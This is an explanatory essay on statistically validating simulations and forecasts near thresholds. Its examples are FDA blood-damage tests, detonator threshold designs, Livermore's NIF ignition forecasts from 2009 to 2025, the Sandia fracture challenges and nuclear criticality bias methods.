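The FDA team tested this on a nozzle that resembles parts of blood pumps and catheters. Fast flow exerts a shearing stress that can tear red blood cells, and the team used the simulator to check whether the stress stayed below the damaging level. Three laboratories supplied five sets of measurements at each of two flow rates. The model passed at the lower rate, even though its peak stress was about 33% off, because neither the simulated nor the measured stress exceeded 60 pascals and damage begins above 100. At the higher rate,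 the error was only about 20%, but the measured peak was around 110 pascals, the intervals overlapped, and the model failed. Separating the intervals at one location would have taken more than eight samples, and Hariharan and colleagues add that no practical number would be enough very close to the limit.

The next table shows what three and ten measurements can achieve under each measure. In the last row, the simulation, experiment and safety limit all have the same standard deviation u and the same number of samples.

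| Quantity | With 3 measurements | With 10 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Average area for a perfect prediction | 0.69σ | 0.39σ |
| Smallest miss that a t-test rejects | 2.5s | 0.72s |
| Half-width of the tolerance interval | 6.9s | 3.0s |
| Gap between Ω and E that the FDA criterion requires | 4.5u | 1.9u |

FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* warns that the criterion, used alone, can pass a model whose values are inaccurate but harmless. The FDA therefore wants it combined with other checks. The criterion also requires a limit known independently of the simulator. Blood researchers have measured the stress that causes damage, but a fusion designer may use the same code to predict both the state of the fuel and the state needed for ignition. An error in the code could then shift S and T together.

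### Yes-or-no outcomes

Often the question is simply whether the system crossed the threshold. Let p be the forecast probability of crossing, and let o be 1 if it crosses and 0 if it doesn't. The two standard scores for such a forecast are

$$\text{log score} = o\ln p + (1-o)\ln(1-p), \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2$$

A good forecast has a high log score and a low Brier score. With either score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If the system doesn't cross the threshold, forecasts that gave crossing a 99% and a 99.9% chance get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score seems better suited to thresholds, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of disaster can determine whether anyone runs the experiment.

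The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. If one forecast gives a 74% chance of crossing the threshold (a figure from the record of fusion forecasts) and another gives 50%, a crossing favours the first by 0.74/0.50, or 1.48 to 1. If the two forecasts started at even odds, a crossing would raise the first's probability from 50% to 60%. A failure to cross would favour the second by 0.50/0.26, or 1.92 to 1.

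To find out how many trials would separate them, take the average change in the log of the odds when 74% is right:

$$0.74\,\ln\frac{0.74}{0.50} + 0.26\,\ln\frac{0.26}{0.50} \approx 0.120$$

The natural log of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 25 trials on average. But after 25 trials, there is only about an even chance that the odds have reached 20 to 1, and a 9% chance that they favour the wrong forecast.

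| Correct forecast | Rival forecast | Average trials for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 149 |
| 74% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 42 |

The trials don't all have to have the same probability. Suppose one forecaster gives three different shots chances of 90%, 70% and 40% of crossing the threshold, while a rival gives 60% each time. The first two shots cross it and the third doesn't. The factors are 0.9/0.6, 0.7/0.6 and 0.6/0.4, which multiply to 2.6 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster. Adding up the log scores gives the same answer. The average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.23, which also favour the first forecaster. Pooling lets testers combine results from different shots, and it gives most weight to those on which the forecasters disagreed.

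A forecaster can outscore a rival and still be badly calibrated. A simple check is to compare the sum of the forecast probabilities with the number of successes. Ten independent forecasts of 74% should produce 7.4 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Five successes would be a little low but only weak evidence of poor calibration, even though a true rate of 50% would produce five on average.

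Recording only a yes or no from each experiment also discards information. In the margin formula, a simulator that correctly predicts a margin of 3σ gives a 99.9% chance of crossing, while a rival that predicts 2σ gives 98%. Nearly every trial succeeds under both, so it takes about 170 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct simulator. If the experimenters know σ and can measure the margin itself, about six trials are enough.

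### Fifty-nine successes in a row

Engineers often have no rival forecast and simply want to show that a device is reliable. If its true reliability is R, it succeeds n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. To show reliability R with confidence C, they need a run long enough that a device with lower reliability would produce it with probability at most 1 − C:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 straight successes, or 93 trials with at most one failure. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence takes 299 straight successes. At that confidence, three straight successes show only that the reliability is at least 37%, and ten show that it is at least 74%.

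Measuring the margin helps here too, by reducing the number of experiments needed. If the margins follow a bell curve and ten measurements average at least 2.9 times their standard deviation, a one-sided tolerance interval gives the same assurance as the 59 successes. With three measurements, the average must be at least 7.7 times the standard deviation. The reduction depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption, which ten measurements can hardly check in the tails.

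### Locating a threshold with pass/fail tests

So far, the forecast has supplied the threshold. Experimenters can also try to locate it themselves, as makers of detonators do. Each detonator has its own threshold, and firing energy x at it reveals only whether that threshold is above or below x. The test uses up the detonator or may alter it, so the next test needs another one. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

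$$P(\text{fires at } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right)$$

Probit regression finds the values of μ and s that make the observed results most probable.

Fitting a threshold μ and its spread s works only if the results overlap, that is, if at least one detonator fires at a lower energy than one that fails to fire. Suppose detonators fail to fire at energies 1, 2 and 3, and fire at 4, 5 and 6. A perfect step anywhere between 3 and 4 gives these results with probability 1, so the best fit has s = 0 and no unique μ. The software may then report an implausibly sharp threshold or fail to converge. But the threshold may not be sharp, since the same results have a probability of 41% with μ = 3.5 and s = 1, and 17% with μ = 3.5 and s = 2. An analyst can get a nonzero estimate of s by adding a prior based on similar devices, but with six tests the estimate will depend heavily on that prior.

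In the up-and-down method, which Dixon and Mood published in 1948, the experimenter lowers the energy by a fixed step after each firing and raises it by the same step after each failure to fire. The tests soon cluster around μ, so the method estimates μ efficiently, but it gives little information about s or about the energy at which 99.9% of detonators fire. It also requires a good guess at the step size. If the step is much larger than s, the tests can alternate between two energies, one where every detonator fires and one where none does, and the results never overlap.

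Barry Neyer's 1994 sequential design uses a computer to choose each energy based on all the results so far. It begins with something like a binary search, jumping between high and low energies until it has both outcomes, and narrows the gap until the results overlap. Then it picks the energy that should add the most information about μ and s together. For a bell curve, the best energies are about 1.14s above and below μ, where 87% and 13% of detonators fire. The design depends less on a good initial guess for s than the up-and-down method does, because it searches for overlap.

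No experimental design can locate a threshold precisely with only a few tests. Even if every test were run exactly at μ, the standard error of the estimated threshold would be about 1.25s/√n, which is 0.72s for three tests and 0.40s for ten. This formula assumes a large sample and a known s, so the real error with three tests is probably larger. Fusion laboratories, unlike detonator makers, can't afford dozens of tests or set the energy precisely.

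### Repeats that are not identical

All these counts assume that the trials are independent. They also assume that the trials share the same conditions, unless each has its own forecast. *Validation in Fusion Research* (2008) lists several experiments at each condition as the key requirement even for a simple comparison of simulated and measured averages. Real repeats often violate these assumptions, which usually makes the data less informative than the number of trials suggests.

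Hidden differences between batches weaken the test the most. Suppose half of all production batches are perfect and devices in the other half work 90% of the time, so the average reliability is 95%. An engineer who draws all 59 devices from one batch will see 59 successes about 50% of the time, compared with 5% if each device came from a different, randomly chosen batch. Testing a single batch therefore gives strong evidence about that batch but little about production as a whole.

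If every pair of trials has a correlation ρ, then for estimating a success rate, n trials are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 25 trials are worth 7.4, and no number of trials is worth more than ten. The storage-tank analysis illustrates how easily this can happen. Choudhary and colleagues pooled ten data points, but these came from five locations in each of two tests. Anything peculiar to one test could have affected all five of its points, so the effective number may have been closer to two than ten.

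Variation in the conditions also makes a threshold look less sharp. If the energy that reaches each detonator varies around its setting with standard deviation τ, probit regression estimates √(s² + τ²) instead of s. A steady drift is worse because the threshold itself moves. If each shot benefits from lessons learned on the last, the up-and-down method follows that moving threshold, and a run of successes late in the series is weak evidence about the early design.

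Experimenters can recover some of this information by measuring the conditions of every shot and making a separate prediction for each shot. They can pool these predictions using the u values or the log score. If they learn the conditions only after the shot, the predictions are hindcasts and can't replace frozen forecasts.

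## How did the forecasts of fusion ignition turn out?

Physicists have forecast ignition at NIF since its first experiments, initially with simulators alone and later with simulators fitted statistically to earlier shots. They use "ignition" to mean either breakeven, which is a target gain above 1, or meeting the Lawson criterion, which requires the fuel to heat itself faster than it loses heat. The National Academy of Sciences adopted the breakeven definition in 1997, and AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) describes breakeven as NIF's goal since 2009. The August 2021 shot met only the Lawson criterion, and the December 2022 shot met both. Neither definition counts the electricity that powers the laser. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) puts that electricity at more than 300 megajoules for the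 December shot, which released about 3 megajoules of fusion energy.

The "probability of ignition" that Livermore's physicists publish is the probability of a gain above 1. It depends heavily on whether the fuel passes the physical threshold just below that gain.

### The first campaign, 2009 to 2012

NIF's first designers relied on codes that physicists had tested on smaller lasers. Livermore's earlier laser, Nova, delivered 120 kilojoules (timeline in Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*). By 2012 NIF delivered 1.85 megajoules, about 15 times as much, so its targets were far outside the range where anyone had checked the codes against measurements. The codes predicted that these targets would ignite, or at least heat themselves strongly.

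In May 2012 the US Department of Energy convened ten outside physicists to review the campaign to reach ignition at the National Ignition Facility (NIF). *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized their views that July. The campaign tracked its progress with an "ignition threshold factor", calculated from the neutron yield and the areal density of the compressed fuel (its density multiplied by its thickness). A factor of 1 corresponds to a yield of 1 megajoule, and significant self-heating should appear at 0.3 to 0.5. NIF had reached 0.1, below both levels.

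The energy fell even further short of the goal than that number did. NIF's highest-compression shot up to then, in March 2012, produced about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ neutrons. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and 17.6 million electronvolts of energy, so the shot yielded about 1.2 kilojoules, little more than a thousandth of a megajoule. Raising the factor tenfold would have raised the energy nearly a thousandfold, mostly through self-heating.

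All the reviewers praised the laser, the targets and the instruments. In his summary, Crandall attributes the failure to the codes, which had predicted ignition or substantial self-heating for the designs that NIF was firing. He takes this as evidence of "a significant lack of fidelity". He also calls the codes of "limited utility" for choosing the next experiments. This criticism was perhaps more damaging, since a programme with few shots needs its codes mainly to make that choice.

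NIF's laser heats the inside of a small metal cylinder called a hohlraum, which fills with X-rays that make the capsule implode. The X-rays drove the capsule less efficiently than the codes predicted, and to match the measured implosions, physicists had to apply a time-varying correction to the X-ray flux that reached 60%. Shortly before the review, a better description of how the capsule wall responds to pressure reduced the correction to about 20%. Much of the apparent error in the X-rays had therefore come from the model of the wall. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan demonstrated the same confounding with their simple machine, where a fitted input compensates for a mistake elsewhere in the model.

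The codes also mispredicted another threshold, the point at which the capsule wall mixes into the fuel. As a capsule implodes, part of its wall burns away and drives the rest inward. A thinner remaining wall moves faster but is more likely to break up and mix into the fuel. The designers expected to burn the wall down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but in the experiments mixing became a problem at 0.40 milligrams. The neutron yield dropped sharply, in what Crandall calls a "mix cliff", at implosion speeds above 300 kilometres per second, while the designers were aiming for 370.

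The fuel reached 85% of the areal density needed for ignition, which the reviewers considered a major accomplishment, but its pressure was still only a third to a half of what ignition required. Someone who followed only the areal density would have thought the campaign was close to ignition.

On the whole, the outside reviewers' forecasts were better than the codes' over seven months but rather poor over a decade. The reviewers called ignition before the end of 2012 "highly unlikely", and it did not happen. Some thought that NIF might achieve measurable self-heating by then, but Kustowski and colleagues date its first demonstration to 2013. Several were optimistic about ignition within a few years, but it took nine years by the Lawson criterion and ten by target gain. Some were too pessimistic and questioned whether NIF had enough energy to ignite a capsule at all.

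### Explaining a shot three years later

In 2015, a Livermore team led by Dan Clark published new simulations of the March 2012 shot. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) compares simulated and measured neutron yields. A one-dimensional simulation, which treats the implosion as a perfect sphere, gave 125 times the measured yield. The best two-dimensional simulations published earlier gave 15 times the measured yield, and the updated three-dimensional simulation gave 1.5 times.

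Later simulations improved by accounting for imperfections that earlier ones had left out or underestimated. The X-rays pushed on the capsule more unevenly than expected. The tent, a thin plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place, left a mark that grew during the implosion. In some shots, more of the capsule wall than expected mixed into the fuel.

A later paper by Clark's team, excerpted in slides by Kustowski and colleagues, breaks the loss down by cause. In two-dimensional simulations of each cause on its own, uneven X-rays cut the yield by a factor of about 8, the tent by 15, and surface roughness by 5. These factors multiply to 600, but a two-dimensional simulation with all of them cut the yield by a factor of about 30, and the three-dimensional one by about 50. The order of importance also changes between designs. In a September 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, uneven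 X-rays cut the yield by a factor of about 20 and the tent by only 5. A correction learned from one shot would therefore have been wrong for the other unless the code represented each cause separately.

The agreement is stronger evidence than a fit made by adjusting an arbitrary parameter, because experiments after 2012 had identified the missing effects. But the team already knew the correct result. Modelers keep looking for missing losses when a simulation's yield is far too high, and have less reason to look once it comes close. A simulation that still lacks one loss and exaggerates another can agree just as well. Adding detail does not guarantee accuracy either. Osolin reports that the campaign's own earlier post-shot simulations, some of them high-resolution and three-dimensional, consistently gave yields three to ten times too high.

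The remaining factor of 1.5 makes no practical difference at 1.2 kilojoules, but it can decide the outcome near ignition. The August 2021 shot yielded 1.37 megajoules, and 1.5 times that would have been past breakeven. For these reasons, the 2015 result is good evidence that the team had found the main causes of the 2012 failure, but much weaker evidence that the code could predict when a new design would ignite.

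NIF meanwhile made progress by changing its designs. Its physicists reshaped the laser pulse to make implosions more stable, then replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, and then enlarged the capsules. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* counts more than 120 shots with frozen fuel over eight years, none of which ignited, and says that their neutron output was well below expectations. Before the first ignition, *Generalized Lawson Criteria for Inertial Confinement Fusion*, a Livermore technical report, judged the best shots to be "very close to the ignition threshold". That may have been true of the fuel's condition, but the report gave no date for ignition, and reaching it still took several redesigns.

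Livermore also began to correct its simulations with machine learning. *Data-driven models for improved preshot predictions of ICF experiments at the NIF*, a 2021 conference abstract, describes a neural network trained first on simulations and then on real shots, so that it captures the systematic difference between them. *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (Kawamoto, July 2021) reported that this approach had cut prediction errors from as much as 110% to less than 7%. No shot had yet ignited, so that figure came only from shots below ignition. The record shot a month later surprised its designers, who may not have used the new method.

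### From five shots to a forecast

Livermore repeated its August 2021 shot, whose yield most of its accounts put at about 1.35 megajoules, four times, and all four repeats were much weaker. These five shots were the first set of nominally identical shots close to ignition that Livermore's statisticians had to work with. They used the set to estimate how much goes wrong in a typical shot, then calculated what the same faults would do to a new design.

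Kustowski and colleagues began by using eight inputs to a capsule simulation to represent what can go wrong. Three describe the X-ray drive's shock timing, peak power and length. Another sets how much capsule material mixes into the fuel. One represents a lopsided push that makes the whole capsule drift, and two represent pushes that squash or stretch it, one at the peak of the drive and one at its end. The last is a multiplier on the highest-energy X-rays, which can heat the fuel too early. They call these inputs "degradations" and note that they are hard to observe or simulate directly.

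The team then used Livermore's HYDRA code to run about 30,000 two-dimensional simulations with different combinations of the eight inputs, and trained a neural network to imitate the results. The team needed this surrogate because the next step takes about a million evaluations.

That next step is to infer, from the measurements of a shot, which degradations could have produced them. The measurements include the neutron yield, the temperature, size and shape of the hot fuel, its drift, the time of peak burning, and the share of neutrons that lost energy on their way out, which indicates how well the fuel was compressed. The team searched for matching inputs with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a guided random walk. From a starting set of inputs, the computer proposes a small random change, such as slightly more mixing. If the new inputs are more probable, given the measurements and the priors,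 it moves to them. If they are a third as probable, it moves with a probability of one third and otherwise stays where it is. After many such steps, the share of time spent in any region of inputs approximates that region's posterior probability.

Analysing one shot gives a distribution of plausible degradations for that shot. The team combined the distributions from the August 2021 shot and its repeats into one for the whole design, with an average for each degradation and an estimate of how the degradations vary together. In Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, team member Kelli Humbird describes it as "a distribution of things that go wrong".

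To forecast a new design, the team must know how that design responds to the same faults. Another 30,000 simulations would take too long, since there may be only two weeks between receiving a design and the shot. The team therefore runs a few dozen at carefully chosen inputs and adjusts the existing neural network to fit them, a shortcut called transfer learning. It then draws many sets of degradations from the distribution and feeds each into the adjusted network. The probability of ignition is the fraction of predicted yields that exceed the laser energy.

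A simpler method would be to fit a bell curve to the measured yields. Kustowski and colleagues point out that real yields need not follow a bell curve, and that their method predicts several measurements together. Its bigger advantage is that its results can be applied to a design nobody has fired, whereas a bell curve fitted to the old design's yields contains no information about how a thicker capsule would respond.

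The weakest assumption is that the new design will have the same faults as the old one, to the same degree. This is plausible for errors in the laser beams but less so for capsules, whose quality varies from batch to batch. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that Annie Kritcher, the principal designer, called capsule defects the "main driver" of performance and said they were harder to model and predict.

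The distribution also rests on very few shots. Kustowski and colleagues illustrate it with four, the August shot and three of its repeats. Describing how eight quantities vary together takes 44 numbers (eight averages, eight spreads and 28 correlations), but four shots with seven kinds of measurement each provide only 28 readings. Unless the team restricted the distribution in some way, much of its shape must therefore have come from the simulations and prior judgement. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023) does list "expert priors" among the ingredients of the forecast.

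The method also treats nearly all of the code's errors as degradations, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach gives the code's own error a separate term. If HYDRA leaves out some loss of energy, the random walk will tend to fit the low yield with more mixing or a more lopsided drive. That works well for the design that supplied the data, but it works for a new design only if the missing loss changes with the design in the same way as the degradation fitted in its place. The correction to the X-ray flux in 2012 suggests it might not.

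### What were the odds in December 2022?

In September 2022 NIF raised its laser energy by 8%, from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules. Kritcher's team used the extra energy to drive a slightly thicker capsule, which her HYDRA simulations suggested would be cleaner and more tolerant of defects. The first such shot yielded more than 1 megajoule but did not reach breakeven. For the next one, the designers used their usual methods to make the implosion more symmetrical, and used machine learning only for the forecast.

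According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's June 2023 article *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the statisticians finished that forecast in late November and presented it to the laboratory's leadership a few days before the shot. On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules.

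Livermore has since published three different pairs of probabilities, each with one for this design and one for the August 2021 design. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these pairs. The first shows how far the redesign moved the margin, in units of the ordinary scatter between shots. It assumes that the margin formula applies and that the scatter was the same for both designs. The second shows the joint probability of six results that were known by the time of publication: five shots of the older design that did not reach breakeven, and one success in December 2022.

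| Where the figures appeared | December 2022 design | August 2021 design | Implied change in margin | Probability of the six known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore article, June 2023 | 50.2% | 17.3% | 0.9σ | 19% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% | 1.4σ | 33% |
| Paper in *Science*, August 2025 | 74% | 0.5% | 3.2σ | 72% |

The frozen forecast was almost certainly the one near 50%. FedScoop reports that Livermore's director, Kim Budil, spoke of a "better than 50% chance" at a press conference on 13 December 2022. *Predicting fusion ignition*, Imperial College London's announcement of a talk about the work, says the team calculated a probability of around 50% a week before the shot. In insideHPC's *Due Credit* (2022), Brian Spears, who led the modelling, says that for the first time ignition was the most likely outcome.

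Budil's statement seems to be the earliest public one, and it came eight days after the shot, so outsiders have to take the date of the forecast on trust. But the accounts agree with each other, and a team that made up a forecast afterwards would probably have claimed a probability higher than about 50%.

The 74% probably came later. Gizmodo describes it as the probability that the model assigned to the 2022 experiment, but also reports that changes to the model's physics raised its predictions from 50% to 70%. This evidence is indirect and comes from a journalist's paraphrase. It is unclear from Livermore's talks and articles which shots and which version of the model produced each row, or why the older design's chance fell from 17.3% to 7% within five months. In August 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced the *Science* paper by saying that researchers had successfully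 predicted ignition "days ahead" of the shot. According to the earlier accounts, Livermore did not give odds of three to one in advance, although readers who combine the announcement with the 74% will naturally conclude that it did.

Gizmodo mistakenly calls the change from 50% to 70% an increase in accuracy. We would expect a better model to give a higher probability to an event that has already happened, but we would expect the same of a model that people adjusted after learning the result. Between the first and last rows of the table, the predicted probability of success rose for the design that succeeded and fell to nearly zero for the design that had failed five times. The revised model may well be better, but only later shots can show whether it is.

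The three versions differ more on how much the redesign helped than on the December shot. The new design moved the margin by about one σ in the first version and by more than three in the last. The size of this improvement matters more for planning the next upgrade, and one successful shot provides very little evidence about it.

The forecast also included a range of yields. According to the June 2023 article, the projected yield was two to three times the 2021 record, or roughly 2.7 to 4 megajoules. This is hard to reconcile with a 50.2% chance of exceeding 2.05 megajoules, which puts half of the predicted yields below about 1.5 times the record. Perhaps the projection described the most probable outcomes if the fuel ignited. Spears recalls that the measured yield fell towards the upper end of the forecast's central 50% region. This is evidence for the forecast, though the measured yield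 would fall outside that region half the time even if the forecast were accurate. Humbird says in the same article that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". She hoped to repeat the exercise on the next several shots in 2023.

### The shots since then

NIF had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025 under the gain definition, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Achieving Fusion Ignition* and *Igniting the future*, from the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, together list the first eight.

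| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The ninth, in June 2025, came from a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The team had cut windows into the hohlraum to let X-rays out for other experiments. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the yield as 2.4 megajoules. Brian Haines, one of the experiment's designers, told reporters that the smallest loss of energy or disturbance could have prevented ignition. The team doesn't seem to have published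 a probability of ignition beforehand.

The shot of 8 October 2023 broke even at the old laser energy of 1.9 megajoules, at which five shots of the 2021 design had failed to do so. The increase in laser energy was therefore not essential, at least once the designers had improved other things. However, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NIF Experiments and Record-Breaking Results* (2025) describes performance as very sensitive to laser energy, and says that higher energy makes results more robust and less variable. The table gives only limited support for this, because it leaves out every shot that fell short and so makes the results look less variable than they are. Its three shots at 2.2 megajoules differ by a factor of only about 1.5, whereas the five shots of the 2021 design differed by a factor of more than 5.

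NIF must have had a fair number of failed attempts. Livermore counts the November 2024 shot as the sixth ignition, so by that count no other shot ignited between December 2022 and the end of July 2023, or between February and November 2024. Livermore does not seem to have published a list of failures. Kustowski and colleagues mention about ten full-scale fusion experiments a year, while Humbird told Gizmodo that NIF can make a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year. At those rates, NIF would have fired 28 to 68 such shots from December 2022 to October 2025, and ten ignitions would be a success rate of 15% to 36%. This estimate is very rough, because some of the shots had other purposes.

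Testing the forecasting method would require these missing results. Kustowski and colleagues write in the abstract of their talk that they also predicted later shots, which "begin to form a validation set". In their slides they make the stronger claim that later shots of the 2.05-megajoule design "validated the predictions", above a plot that marks the most probable 50% of outcomes. About half the shots should fall outside that region. If nearly all of them fell inside, the plot would look good, but the forecast would have overstated the uncertainty.

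The failed shots could also affect whether the 48% chance of ignition looks accurate. At ten full-scale shots a year, about six would have taken place between the first ignition and the second. If all six had repeated the December design, each with a 48% chance of igniting, the probability that none would ignite was 2%. Some probably used different designs or had other aims, so this isn't evidence that 48% was too high. Nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether it was without a list of the shots.

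The largest improvement since then came from the capsule. Its diamond wall contains a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from the hardest X-rays. In older capsules, the tungsten layer had sharp edges, which simulations indicated made the implosion less stable. Livermore then tried a layer in which the amount of tungsten rises and falls gradually. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, says that two shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable earlier shot. The simulators correctly indicated the direction of the change, but the report gives no advance estimate of its size.

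The two shots were almost certainly those of February and April 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) describes the April shot as a retest of the design that had given 5 megajoules, and attributes the extra 3.6 megajoules to a better target and better laser delivery. The yields of two shots with the same design and nearly the same laser energy thus differed by a factor of 1.7, even well above breakeven. Higher yields may also make the measurements harder to interpret. According to *Learning interpretable ICF hot spot models with deep learning*, a 2025 conference abstract, the simple models physicists use to infer the state of the hot fuel may lose accuracy when the fuel changes as fast as it does in these shots.

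In 2026 NIF has operated under a temporary limit on laser energy, which Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, attributes to increased damage to the laser's optics. If the limit pushes some designs back towards breakeven, their outcomes will be harder to predict and more useful for testing a forecast.

The most specific predictions that Livermore has published in advance are probably those for three untested designs in the November 2023 slides. All three assume 2.05 megajoules of laser light and a capsule with less tungsten than before.

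| Design | Chance of a gain above 1 | Chance of more than 1 MJ | Central half of predicted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 94% | 2.8 to 7.3 MJ |
| B | 93% | 96% | 6.0 to 9.9 MJ |
| C | 74% | 88% | 1.9 to 8.6 MJ |

The 74% for design C seems unrelated to the identical figure for December 2022. Outsiders cannot score the three forecasts, because none gives a date or planned shot number and Livermore's public lists don't say which design each shot used. The shots of February and April 2025 probably used a capsule that was none of the three designs, since the slides don't mention its gradual tungsten layer. Their yields of 5.0 and 8.6 megajoules therefore probably don't test the forecasts, even though at least one of them falls within the central half of the forecast for each design.

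## How do engineers test predictions of fracture and criticality?

Researchers who study how metal tears hold blind contests, in which one group runs the tests and keeps the results secret until other groups have submitted their predictions. This makes their forecasts easier to score than Livermore's. Specialists in nuclear criticality safety work to prevent accidental chain reactions in nuclear fuel during storage, transport or processing. They instead estimate how wrong their simulators tend to be, then stay far enough below the threshold to allow for errors of that size.

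### Three blind contests

In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories, an American engineering laboratory, challenged researchers to predict how a flat panel of stainless steel would tear when pulled slowly at room temperature. The panel had a round-ended slot and several holes, in an arrangement unfamiliar to the competitors. The metal could pull apart in tension or slide apart in shear, and the holes made these two kinds of failure compete. Two of the possible crack paths differed only in whether the crack passed through one extra hole.

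Thirteen teams from over 20 institutions took part in the Sandia Fracture Challenge without direct funding. Each team received a few standard test results for the same steel, fitted a model to them, and predicted when a crack would start and where it would run. In *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, Boyce, Kramer and Fang (2014) report a "striking lack of consistency across research groups" and argue that in many realistic cases the field can offer only rough estimates of the conditions that cause fracture.

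Most of the difficulty was in predicting the failure itself. About two thirds of the teams could predict how the steel would stretch and then deform permanently, but the teams had no agreed model of failure, so a good match on the smooth part of the curve was little guide to where the metal would break. This was partly because the supplied data came from tests of stretching and crack resistance, which contain too little information about failure in shear. No team allowed for small errors in the size and position of the holes, although these could determine which of two competing paths a crack followed.

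For the second contest, in 2014, Sandia used a sheet of titanium alloy and two loading speeds, the faster of which broke the sheet in about a tenth of a second. Fourteen teams predicted the forces, the displacements and the crack path. Metal that deforms quickly heats up before the heat can escape, and hot metal is softer, so predicting the fast test required additional physics. *Sandia fracture challenge 2* (Karlson, Foulk and colleagues, 2016) describes one team's entry and concludes that a prediction has to couple heat with deformation and allow for the alloy's strength varying with direction. The team's initial model had assumed equal strength in every direction. *The Second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, 2016) adds that teams applied the loads and supports inconsistently in their simulations and had difficulty fitting their models to limited engineering data.

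The third contest used a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities that conventional machine tools could not have cut. Its 21 teams received much more information, including tests of plain and notched bars from the same print run and X-ray scans of the contest specimens. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019), in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*, found only modest variation between specimens, even though printed metal contains small voids and has a rough surface. Every specimen failed in the same way. They attribute this consistency to the holes, which concentrated the stress so strongly that the small flaws hardly mattered. If a prediction was far from the test results, variation between specimens therefore explains little of the gap.

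Some teams had also become more careful about uncertainty. In *Sandia Fracture Challenge 3*, Karlson, Alleman and colleagues (2019) combined their fit with statistical estimates of uncertainty in the material and the geometry.

Kramer and colleagues discuss human factors, material defects and the difficulty of comparing a simulation with a test. A contest evaluates the modeller and the code together, which is useful because real predictions depend on both. Two teams with the same software can choose different failure models or fit them to different parts of the data. *Assessing ductile rupture predictions through the sandia fracture challenges* (2017) gives this variety as the reason for recruiting many volunteer teams instead of testing a single approach.

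However, the 13 teams do not count as 13 independent tests, because they all predicted the same panel from the same data and so many of them probably shared some errors. If the errors of any two teams had a correlation of 0.5 (an assumed figure), the formula for correlated trials would make the 13 teams equivalent to about two independent ones. The spread among teams shows how much modellers disagree, but only comparison with the tests can reveal an error that all the teams share, and each contest had only one shape. Sandia releases its data so that others can try new methods on them, but anyone who does so is producing a hindcast, because the outcome is already known.

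### From old experiments to a bias

Criticality codes calculate k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself at 1. Below 1, a single stray neutron leads on average to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons, counting itself. That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.90 and 100 at k = 0.99. The formula has the same shape as the feedback example with two rival fits, but here everyone knows that the threshold is at 1. The uncertain part is the k of a real system, because the codes use approximations and imperfect measurements of how neutrons interact with materials.

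The main evidence about a code's errors comes from critical experiments, in which laboratories brought an arrangement of nuclear material to a k of about 1 under controlled conditions. Researchers have carried out thousands of these experiments, and an international handbook contains reviewed descriptions of many. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the basic method for using them in *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) and the current guidance in *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025).

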